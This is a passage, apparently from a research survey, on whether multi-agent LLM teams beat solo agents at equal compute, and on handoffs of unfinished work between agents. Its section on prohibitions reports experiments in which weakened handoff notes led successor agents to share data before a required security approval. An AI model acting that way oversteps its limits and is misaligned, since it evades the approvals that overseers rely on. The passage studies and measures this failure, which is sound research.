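Providers reduce this cost through caching. They store their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text. At each turn of the 50-turn conversation, the agent has already processed everything except the two latest messages, so only 19,400 of the 245,000 tokens are new. The table compares this conversation with a solo agent that writes 10,000 tokens in one go. The prices are invented, at $10 per million tokens written, $2 per million read and $0.20 per million read from the cache. The table leaves out the task description.

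| Unit | Solo, one response | Pair, 50 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All tokens | 10,000 | 255,000 |
| Money without caching | $0.10 | $0.59 |
| Money with caching | $0.10 | $0.18 |

These two budgets are equal if measured by output tokens, but the pair processes about 25 times as many tokens overall. Caching lowers the bill but not the token count. It stops working if the harness edits or summarises earlier messages, because the new prompt no longer begins with the same text as the old one.

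Solo agents also reread earlier text, because the harness resends the whole history after every tool call. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a solo customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. With a model that reasons at length before it answers, the ratio was about 17 to 1, and ignoring the cache discount would have overstated that agent's cost by 42%. Yang and Shi matched output tokens because matching all tokens would mostly have penalized a team for its duplicated prompts. A company that has to pay for those prompts might reasonably match the money spent instead.

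### The cost of testing every pairing

N models form N self-pairings and N(N − 1)/2 mixed pairings. Each mixed pairing has to run both ways round, so there are N + N(N − 1) = N² versions in total. The 32 models in the maze experiment would need 1,024 versions. With 100 runs for each self-pairing and 50 for each mixed version, there would be 52,800 conversations, compared with 3,200 runs for each solo condition. If every conversation lasted 50 turns of 200 tokens, the agents would read about 12.9 billion tokens of earlier messages.

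This is why researchers usually test a selection of mixed pairs. A smaller test would pair every model with the same three partners in both orders, which takes about 192 versions instead of 1,024. It would show which models work well with those partners, though the maze results suggest that a partner that suits one model may not suit another.

### What an unequal comparison can show

No experiment can match two systems on every resource at once. *PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources that a researcher should record: thinking tokens, all tokens, money, elapsed time, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools or checkers. The researcher decides which to match before looking at the results.

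The framework also includes a rule for comparisons in which the team and the solo system use different amounts of compute. If a solo system uses no more compute than the team and does at least as well, coordination has brought no gain. If a solo system uses at least as much compute as the team and does worse, the team has a real advantage over that system. The result is undetermined if the team uses more compute and does better, or uses less and does worse. The solo system may also consist of several separate attempts whose answers are combined by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, as long as each attempt is made without access to the others.

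Under this rule, the lead-and-member pair's win in CooperBench's rerun is inconclusive, because the pair used more agent time than the solo agent. The rule also makes the experiments below easier to interpret, few of which used exactly equal compute.

### The argument that one agent should do at least as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect that dividing a fixed budget among several agents won't help. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a solo agent can read, and M the messages that the agents in a team pass on. Their argument rests on four premises:

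1. The messages come from the context. An agent may choose its words at random, but it has no source of information about Y other than C.
2. Processing a text cannot add information about the answer. In symbols, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C), where I measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a standard theorem called the data processing inequality.
3. Whatever a team can work out from M, a solo agent can work out from C, because it could write the same messages itself and then reason from them in the same way. The lowest achievable error rate from C is therefore no higher than the lowest from M.
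4. The solo agent makes full use of C within its budget.

Suppose the context gives two authors' birth years as 1931 and 1938, and the question is how many years apart they were born. If the first agent reports only that one author is older, the second has to guess. A solo agent that wrote the same note could still look back at the years. Even a perfect note couldn't give the second agent more information than the context contains.

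The first three premises establish what an ideal reader could do. Whether a real model does it is an empirical question that depends on the fourth premise.

### Questions with a fixed thinking budget

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts, taken from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. They ran four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These systems answer in text without using tools, so they are simpler than the agents in the previous sections.

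The solo model could use the whole thinking budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in turn, and an aggregator wrote the answer. In the debate, two models answered separately and then criticised each other's answers. In the ensemble, several models answered separately and a judge picked one answer. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and both datasets.

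| Thinking budget in tokens | Solo | Sequential | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The solo model had the highest average at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. As the budget grew, it kept its lead over the sequential team, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point. With enough budget, most of the team designs did about as well as the solo model, but no better.

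The budgets were ceilings, and the models often stopped well below them. With a ceiling of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between 217 and 286 thinking tokens alone and between 483 and 565 as a sequential team, depending on which of the two systems got the question right. The solo model did better with about half as many tokens, which strengthens the case for it. But a similar gap would weaken the evidence for debate on MuSiQue, where copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro debating each other beat the solo model by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. If those debates also used more tokens than the solo model, the result doesn't show whether debate would win at equal compute.

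Tran and Kiela counted how often each system was right when the other was wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the solo model was right on 124 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. McNemar's test, from the previous section, gives z = (124 − 72) / √196 = 3.7, so the difference is well beyond chance. For Qwen3-30B, the counts were 96 and 60, with z = 2.9.

The team had one advantage in its reasoning, where it considered about twice as many people, places and other named things as solo Gemini 2.5 Flash and sometimes came across an answer that the solo model never considered. But it also drifted away from the question more often. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the solo model got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

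### Where the premises can fail

Premise 1 fails if an agent knows something missing from C. In the maze, each agent sees cells that its partner can't, so its messages give the partner new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example in which three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is whether the number of 1s is odd. Knowing one or two of the bits leaves the odds at 50:50, but knowing all three gives the answer.

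A solo agent with all three bits would know the answer too, so private information gives a team an advantage only over a solo agent that lacks it. Comparing a team with such an agent can be right in practice, for instance when two companies won't share their data, but it is little help in deciding whether to split up a task that one agent could read in full.

Private information doesn't guarantee a gain either. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent in a debate saw only part of the evidence. The debates did better than a pool of independent answers that had a smaller budget. But they did worse than a placebo in which the messages' content did not match, and worse than random guessing among the four options.

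Premise 4 is weaker for long or messy contexts, because language models tend to overlook relevant passages and follow irrelevant ones. To imitate this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B in four ways, with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens.

| Damage | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Replace tokens with a mask symbol | Solo ahead | Team ahead |
| Replace tokens with random ones | Solo ahead | Team clearly ahead |
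| Delete tokens | Solo ahead | Solo slightly ahead |
| Add irrelevant sentences | Solo ahead | Solo ahead |

For the first three kinds, light damage affected 30% of the tokens and heavy damage 70%. The sequential team won only when most of the text consisted of masks or random words. Tran and Kiela suggest that working in steps helps filter out misleading material.

If both systems read the same damaged text, as the description of the experiment suggests, the theorem still applies to what remained. The team then had no more information than the solo agent, so it must have used that information better. A solo agent might get the same benefit by first writing a clean summary and then answering from it. The experiment is also weaker evidence about real long contexts than it seems, since these rarely consist mostly of random words. They more often contain a lot of irrelevant material, and the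 solo model stayed ahead in that condition. Because the experiment used only one model and one dataset, it suggests where teams might help but doesn't establish a general rule.

Parallel work is a different kind of exception, because the argument concerns accuracy, not elapsed time. Four agents that each read a quarter of a large archive may finish much sooner than one agent that reads it all, even if their combined answer is slightly worse. Tools also complicate the argument, because an agent that runs a search learns something that was not in its original context. A solo agent could run the same searches, but it might stop before running enough of them.

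Even with a perfect context, the theorem doesn't determine which real system does better at equal compute. An ideal reader extracts everything from a text at once, but a language model often improves when it uses more computation on the same text. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, exchanging messages is one way to use that computation, so only experiments can show whether it is a good one.

### Gains in finance, losses in crafting

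Researchers at Google and MIT ran the largest set of such experiments. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. Unlike the question-answering systems above, these agents worked over many steps with tools. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debated directly with each other. A hybrid team combined both methods, and independent agents worked separately until software joined their outputs.

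| Benchmark | Solo | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Average | 46.6% | 46.3% | 48.8% |

The widely quoted 81% gain is the centralised team's relative improvement on financial research, or 28 percentage points. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than the solo agent, with relative losses ranging from 39% for hybrid teams to 70% for independent agents. Across the four benchmarks, gains and losses largely cancelled out.

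The transcripts suggest why the two extremes differ. To craft a diorite wall, a solo agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third job was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory. In financial research, by contrast, several agents could check different sources at the same time, while the solo agent went through them one by one and often stopped too early.

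#### How equal were the budgets?

Kim and colleagues gave each team and each solo agent the same maximum number of steps in total, but solo agents used 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams used 27.7. Those teams still did worse on PlanCraft, which is strong evidence against them. Their gain in finance is undetermined under the rule above, because a solo agent made to continue for as long as the team might have caught up.

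The paper also reports "successes per 1,000 tokens", with 67.7 for solo agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. These figures can't be literal, since 67.7 would mean one finished task for every 15 tokens. According to Yang and Shi, the original paper reports an average reasoning budget of about 4,800 tokens per trial. At a success rate of 46.6%, that is about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens. The 67.7 can't be percentage points per 1,000 tokens either, because a run would then have used only about 690 tokens.

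If the two figures use the same unit, solo agents had about three times as much success per token. Since the two success rates are almost identical, the centralised teams must then have used about three times as many tokens, which is another sign that compute was unequal.

The paper's original abstract also reports that independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×", which is easy to misread as an increase in the failure rate. A 2026 revision explains that the figure measures extra work caused by coordination failures in the transcripts. Solo agents already failed more than half the time, so the failure rate could not have risen 17-fold, and it rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

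### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues concluded that teams tend to help when a solo agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks, and help little or not at all above that. If this holds, a developer could decide whether to build a team after testing one agent.

The threshold comes from a statistical model that predicts success rates from the task, the model and the team. In the revision, which adds two benchmarks and brings the total to 260 configurations, the coefficient for the number of agents is 0.040. The coefficient for the number of agents combined with the solo success rate is −0.236. If s is the solo success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, adding agents stops helping when

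0.040 − 0.236 × s = 0,

or s = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to a solo success rate of about 45%.

That number is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, but their claim about adding agents rests on the combined coefficient, which is no longer significant once the calculation accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The coefficient that passes their strictest test is the one for the solo success rate alone. It shows that all the systems do better on tasks that a solo agent finds easy, as expected.

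The threshold is also hard to separate from the type of task. In the original four benchmarks, solo agents scored around a third on the two research benchmarks, where some teams did better, and 57% on PlanCraft, where every team did worse. A 45% threshold separates these cases, but so does whether the work can be done in parallel. WorkBench doesn't fit the rule well, because solo agents scored 63% there and decentralised teams still did slightly better.

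The revision reports that the rule held in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations across the two new benchmarks. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the uncertainty is about 20 points either way. As Yang and Shi note, this check also compared the solo agent with the best of four teams, and picking the highest of four noisy scores favours the teams.

Kim and colleagues also use their statistical model to choose among the five arrangements, and report that it picks the best one in 87% of held-out configurations. Google's summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes this as 87% of "unseen tasks". The revision makes clear that the held-out configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the model, and that the model predicts success rates poorly on a new benchmark. Someone with a new kind of task therefore shouldn't expect to choose correctly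 87% of the time.

### The threshold in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the threshold on tasks where an agent has to talk to a customer, which none of the original benchmarks covered. They used the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench, with a language model playing the customer. In their team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. For each model and domain, they ran 50 tasks three times each.

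The solo agent first ran without a limit. The team's three agents then shared a budget of four times what the solo agent wrote in a fairly long conversation (the 75th percentile). The table shows five of the combinations.

| Model and domain | Solo | Team | Output tokens, team relative to solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | 2.8× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | 5.8× |
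| GPT-5-nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5-mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | 4.2× |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | 5.4× |

The solo agent scored clearly below 45% only in the combinations in the first two rows, and the team did worse in both. Of the 13 combinations that passed the researchers' basic technical checks, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one, GPT-5-nano on airline tasks. The team wrote several times as much as the solo agent, so these results are evidence against the team even though the budgets were unequal. With no limit, the team at best matched the solo agent, at 5.5 times its typical output.

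Much of this may be due to one team design. The orchestrator ordered changes to records without seeing the definitions of the tools needed to make them. The second agent executed only a quarter of these orders exactly as issued, and in 13% of cases the orchestrator named a tool that didn't exist. Yang and Shi later gave the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, and the second agent executed 13 of 18 orders exactly as issued, but they did not repeat the full experiment. Their results show that a badly informed planner can ruin a capable model's performance, but not how a better-designed team would have done.

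The choice of simulated customer also affects the results. Switching to the benchmark's usual one turned the GPT-5-nano team's tie on airline tasks into a 10-point lead. Yang and Shi also cite an experiment on an earlier version of the benchmark in which an unchanged agent's score rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when researchers swapped the simulator.

They couldn't establish whether teams help less as models improve, which is the other half of the threshold claim. Plotting a team's gain against the solo score produces a downward slope even when there is no real relationship, because good luck in the solo run raises the solo score and shrinks the measured gain, while bad luck does the reverse. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in solo scores, this effect alone produces a slope of about −0.2.

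To avoid the problem, Yang and Shi rated each model by its solo scores in the other two domains. The slope was then −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68. This interval is compatible with a steep decline, no decline or an increase. The experiment contradicts the prediction that teams gain below 45%, at least for this team, but it can't show that capability makes no difference.

### Separating coordination from extra attempts

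A debate among five models produces at least five attempts at an answer, and several attempts usually beat one even if the models don't communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues (2025), averaged over 14 combinations of a model and a benchmark. A single run was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote on the five agents' opening answers 74.7%, and the full debate 71.5%. The extra attempts therefore added 7.6 points, and the debate that followed took away about 3. Comparing the debate only with a single run would show a 4.5-point gain and hide this loss. The vote can't have used more compute than the debate, because the opening answers were part of the debate.

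A vote over five answers is still a cheap competitor, as the debaters go on to read and write much more. Suppose m agents answer in q rounds, and from the second round on, each reads the previous messages of all the others. The number of independent answers that would cost the same total number of tokens is

mq + (q − 1) · m(m − 1) · r,

where r is the share of one answer's cost that goes on writing rather than reading the prompt. The first term counts the answers, and the second counts the reading of other agents' messages. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the result is 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. A fair vote at equal tokens would thus have 20 answers instead of 5.

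This makes it possible to split a team's lead over a single run into three parts: the gain from a vote among the original agents, the further gain from a larger vote that uses as many tokens as the team, and the remainder, which is attributed to coordination. The remainder can be negative. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, debate scored 1.5 points lower than a vote that used the same number of tokens.

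The same pattern appears in an audit of nine published studies. Of 123 cases in which a team beat a single run, 53 turned into ties or losses when the competitor was a set of several attempts. Averaged over the studies, teams trailed such competitors, or ones with a matched budget, by 4.2 points. The studies used different models, tasks and units, so this average doesn't predict what a particular team will do. But it does show how often the choice of solo condition decides who wins. (How to choose among several attempts when a simple vote won't work is the subject of a later section.)

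Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a simple model of why conversation can hurt agents that already do well. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 30%, and a right agent switches to a wrong answer with probability 10%. If half of the agents are right at first, the next round adds 0.5 × 30% = 15 points and removes 0.5 × 10% = 5, for a gain of 10. If 90% are right, it adds 3 points and removes 9, for a loss of 6. The gains and losses balance at

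0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

The model assumes that an agent is equally easy to sway no matter how many of its partners are right, which is surely too simple. But it shows how a threshold like the one Kim and colleagues propose could arise, and why it would be higher for agents that hold on to correct answers than for agents that give in easily.

### Swarms

Almost none of this evidence covers groups of dozens or hundreds of agents. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and Yang and Shi used three. Within that range, adding agents eventually stopped helping. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 for a team of ten, or 22 times what a solo agent uses. That projection extends beyond the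 teams they fitted it to, and it may not apply to swarms whose agents rarely talk to each other.

A swarm's success shows what many agents can do with a large compute budget. To show that cooperation helped, researchers would need to give the same budget to a solo agent or to separate agents that can't communicate. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities with 45 agents didn't do this, because the sides it compared had unequal budgets. Any advantage for the side with the larger budget could come only from making more attempts.

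A proper control for a group that size could take a lot of compute. If 45 agents each answered twice and read one message from every other agent in between, the formula above gives 90 + 45 × 44 × 0.5 = 1,080 independent answers for the same number of tokens. Smaller controls can still be informative. If 45 agents that couldn't exchange messages found as much as 45 that could, the messages would have added nothing, and the agents without them would also have used fewer tokens.

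## Handoffs of unfinished work

In a handoff, one agent (the predecessor) stops before the task is finished, and another (the successor) continues from what it left. Unlike agents working at the same time, the successor can't ask the predecessor questions. It has only the files and whatever record came with them. Relay inference in the maze experiments was a handoff in which the record was the whole conversation. A single long run can also contain handoffs, with the same model as both predecessor and successor. This happens when the history no longer fits into the text the model can read at once and the harness replaces it with a summary.

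### One interrupted bug fix, passed on in four ways

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted coding agents and gave the same half-finished work to successors, each with one of four kinds of record. One task was to fix a bug involving inherited attributes in Sphinx, a documentation generator. The predecessor had only partly fixed it. Every successor got the original bug report and the files in their current state, and some also got additional information.

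| Record | What the successor gets besides the files | Median length of first prompt, all tasks | Sphinx bug fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | Nothing, so it must work out what changed and why | 7,200 characters | No |
| Full trajectory | Every command, result and edit up to the interruption | 87,000 characters | No |
| Summary | A prose account of the work so far | 9,800 characters | No |
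| Structured state | Fixed fields, which here identified the bug, the relevant test and doubts about the partial fix | 10,000 characters | Yes |

Software fills in some fields of the structured state, such as the changed files and the latest test command. The predecessor's model uses the log to write the rest, including what remains uncertain and what to do next.

The structured record doesn't always work best. On another Sphinx bug, only the successor with the full trajectory succeeded. On a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the successor with the trajectory and the one with the summary both succeeded, but the structured record left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that received it failed. Each successor had one attempt, so chance may explain some of these differences.

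### Handoff debt

Handoff debt is the extra work a successor does because the record it received is inadequate. KC and Budathoki measure it in agent events and cumulative prompt tokens, not elapsed time. An agent event is one entry in the successor's trajectory, either an action by the model or a result returned by a tool. Cumulative prompt tokens are all the tokens the model reads during the takeover, so a text counts again each time the harness resends it.

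The researchers compare each record with files only. If successors need a median of E₀ events with files only and E₁ with a record, the record saves

(E₀ − E₁) / E₀.

The experiment used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would take a programmer between 15 minutes and 4 hours. The predecessor was always Qwen3.6-27B. The software froze the predecessor's work at up to three moments: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed an edit, and after its first edit in response to a failure. All 75 runs reached the first two moments, but only 31 reached the third, which gave 181 handoff points. Three successor models each continued from every point with each of four kinds of record, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table shows the median number of events and the share of tasks solved.

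| Successor | Files only | Full trajectory | Summary | Structured state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 (46.4%) | 41 (52.5%) | 53 (51.4%) | 55 (50.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 (42.5%) | 21 (49.2%) | 33 (44.2%) | 39 (43.6%) |
| Devstral Small 2 | 175 (34.3%) | 73 (49.2%) | 123 (43.6%) | 125 (44.8%) |

Records cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. In a repeat of 40 handoff points, with Qwen as both predecessor and successor and three attempts per record, they cut the median number of events by 43% to 59%.

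Half-finished files alone seem to help a successor little. The predecessors' own, apparently complete runs on the same 75 tasks had medians of 107 events for Qwen, 49 for Gemma and 167 for Devstral. A successor given only the files therefore did about as much work as an agent that started from nothing.

These figures leave out the number of tokens needed to produce the notes, but that number is probably small. A typical trajectory adds about 80,000 characters to the prompt, or roughly 20,000 tokens, and the note's writer has to read it once. A summary saved the Qwen successor about a million tokens of reading.

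#### Fewer steps, but how many more solutions?

The effect on success is less certain. In McNemar's test, the full trajectory significantly raised success for all three successors at the 0.05 level, while the two kinds of note did so only for Devstral. With a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, only Devstral's three gains remain significant. The corrected test still treats the 181 handoff points as independent, although a single task can contribute up to three of them.

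Much of Devstral's gain from having a summary came from leaving correct work alone. At 61 of the handoff points, the predecessor had already solved the task without knowing it. Devstral kept 77% of these solutions intact when it had only the files, and 98% when it had a summary. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary. Of the 110 tasks that still needed work, it solved only 3 more with a summary. The overall success rate therefore reflects both the ability to finish a task and the ability to recognise that it is already finished.

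### Switching between a cheap and a strong model

Users of coding agents sometimes switch models partway through a task. They may start with a cheap model and move to a stronger one when it struggles, or have a strong model do the hard part and a cheap one finish. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested both directions on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, and switched at seven points in the first half of a typical run. The table shows average success rates and costs per task.

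| Condition | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Full trajectory | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by predecessor | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
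| Summary by successor | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |

(The solo scores differ by direction because each comparison includes only tasks that the starting model hadn't finished by the switch.)

#### From cheap to strong

In both pairs, when the strong model took over with the full trajectory, it recovered less than half of its advantage over the weak model. Opus alone beat Haiku alone by 18.5 points, but Opus taking over from Haiku gained 8.5. The takeover also cost more than twice as much as having Opus do the whole task. Each step after the switch cost 2.2 times as much with the full trajectory as with Haiku's summary, because Opus kept rereading Haiku's long history at Opus's prices.

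Ganz and colleagues also calculated the cost of discarding Haiku's work at the switch and letting Opus start again. Including the discarded work, this comes to $0.90 per task, with Opus's full success rate. Even a complete Haiku run followed by a complete Opus run costs only $1.12. For this pair, a single agent starting afresh costs less than the handoff and produces better results. For the GPT pair, restarting is more accurate but costs $0.51, compared with $0.36 for the handoff.

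Discarding the trajectory but keeping the edited files raised success by 3.1 points for Opus and 12.2 for Sol, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The argument in the previous section implies that removing information can't help an ideal reader, so these models must have been using the trajectory badly. They may have followed the weaker model's mistaken steps, much as o3 seemed to imitate its partners in the maze, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

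#### From strong to cheap

The trajectory helped when the expensive model handed off to the cheap one. Haiku gained 11 points from Opus's early work for an extra 10 cents, and Luna came within 5 points of Sol. But handing off to Luna saved little money, because Sol had already done a good part of the work. Without the trajectory, success fell by about 5 points in both pairs, and the cheap models took 1.6 to 2.0 times as many steps after the switch as they did with the predecessor's summary. These extra steps look like the rediscovery that KC and Budathoki measured.

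The gain from passing on only the files when a stronger model takes over from a weaker one seems to contradict *Handoff Debt*, where the full trajectory usually gave the best results. But the successors in *Handoff Debt* were all open models of similar size to the predecessor, and none was much stronger. KC and Budathoki also labelled the trajectory as another agent's history and told successors to verify it, while Ganz and colleagues passed it on without mentioning the change of model. When Ganz and colleagues added a notice for Opus, success rose by only about a point, so presentation probably explains little of the difference in results.

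These results also depend on when the important information arrives. A coding task begins with a full description of the bug, but in another test the user revealed the requirements one at a time. There, moving up to Opus recovered 86% of its advantage, while moving down to Haiku kept only 31%. The successor was always the first model to see the complete task, so its strength mattered more.

### Finding the evidence and continuing the work

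A successor agent may know where the relevant code is and still choose the wrong next step. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, has 1,039 tasks and six successor models.

In 300 tasks, the successor receives a record of GPT-5's first ten actions on a software problem and must name the relevant lines of code. The score is F1, which combines the share of named lines that are relevant with the share of relevant lines that are named. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, including 41 of the 55 relevant ones, so its score was 2 × 41 / (44 + 55) = 0.83.

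The other 739 tasks are synthetic and require the successor to continue the work. The successor may have to keep a user's earlier choices while updating other facts, handle an order whose address is already up to date, or report on half-finished coding. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria. The coding tasks test only the report, since the successor doesn't edit any files. The table shows results with structured state.

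| Successor | Finding evidence (F1) | Continuing: criteria met | Continuing: tasks with all criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.263 | 91.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.261 | 85.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.250 | 89.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.229 | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.192 | 79.5% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.189 | 89.5% | 47.2% |

Gemini's fall from second place to fifth is the best evidence that finding code and continuing unfinished work are different abilities. Finding code mainly requires a model to locate things, while continuing work also requires it to determine which facts are still valid and which actions are already complete. GPT-5.4's first place in continuation is weaker evidence because GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate tasks and helped select those that a model could solve with enough information, which may have favoured it.

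Structured state helped every model find evidence, compared with an equally long extract from the end of the transcript. It kept 93% of the relevant file paths the predecessor had encountered, compared with 13% for the extract. The benefit for continuing the work depends heavily on the scoring. Structured state increased the share of fully correct tasks for all six models, but when Li and colleagues added a criterion about reporting an order's status, the effect became negative for five of them. Most of those reversals were within the margin of error.

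Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met all the criteria in 57.9% of tasks, compared with 85.3% when the researchers gave it the correct current state directly. Many of the errors therefore came from failing to work out the current state from the history.

Sometimes a successor repeats an operation that the record lists as complete. In one order task, Qwen updated the address a second time, used up its four model calls and never submitted the report. Li and colleagues found only two repetitions in 114 runs where the structured state explicitly listed the update. If the repeated operation were a payment, even that rate could be expensive.

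### Prohibitions that turn into advice

A summary can mention every relevant fact and still fail to convey why one of them matters. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to share a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. Policy requires a security review first, and approval is missing. A reviewing agent identifies the problem correctly, but the handoff note then describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

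The researchers describe such a prohibition with four fields: that the agent must stop, what has to happen first, who can authorise it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. They ran 1,296 synthetic office tasks with six model configurations. In every task, the reviewer had found the problem, and the permissions did not change afterwards. The table shows how often the note weakened the prohibition and how often the successor chose the forbidden action.

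| How the note was made | Prohibition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition copied in full | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, but with its fields kept | 27.8% | 0% |
| Worked into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Written after repeated remarks that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for someone later to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

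These rates don't show how often ordinary summaries lose a prohibition, because the researchers designed most of the conditions to make that loss more likely. They also told the successor to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so a successor that went ahead after a prohibition had become a caveat was following its instructions. The experiment mainly shows what happens when a successor is told to trust a note that has weakened a prohibition. Results also differed a lot between models. GPT-5.4-mini's notes weakened 23% of the prohibitions, but none of its runs led to a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the forbidden action in about half of its runs.

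Evaluators who check only the final action can miss damage to the handoff notes. Sun and colleagues gave 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, to two successors each, and 85.2% of the runs ended in the forbidden action. Restoring all four fields reduced this to zero. An instruction to check authorisation also reduced it to zero but left the notes unrepaired, so a third agent that inherited one without the instruction could make the same mistake.

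The explicit order to stop matters most. In a related test, adding only that order eliminated the forbidden actions, while adding only a statement of the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. A note with only "approval is missing" is therefore much less safe than one with "do not send until security approves".

### Observations nobody wrote down

A prohibition can get lost in a handoff even though the predecessor understood it, but other information gets lost because the predecessor didn't yet know what it meant. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studies this second kind of loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules.

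One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how the player must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it. The player knows none of this in advance and can see only a few lamp patterns in one attempt. An agent might lose after pressing the second button and write "second button is dangerous", without mentioning that a lamp was dim. The next agent sees a different pattern but has nothing to compare it with. Neither agent can work out what the lamps mean, although their two observations together might have been enough.

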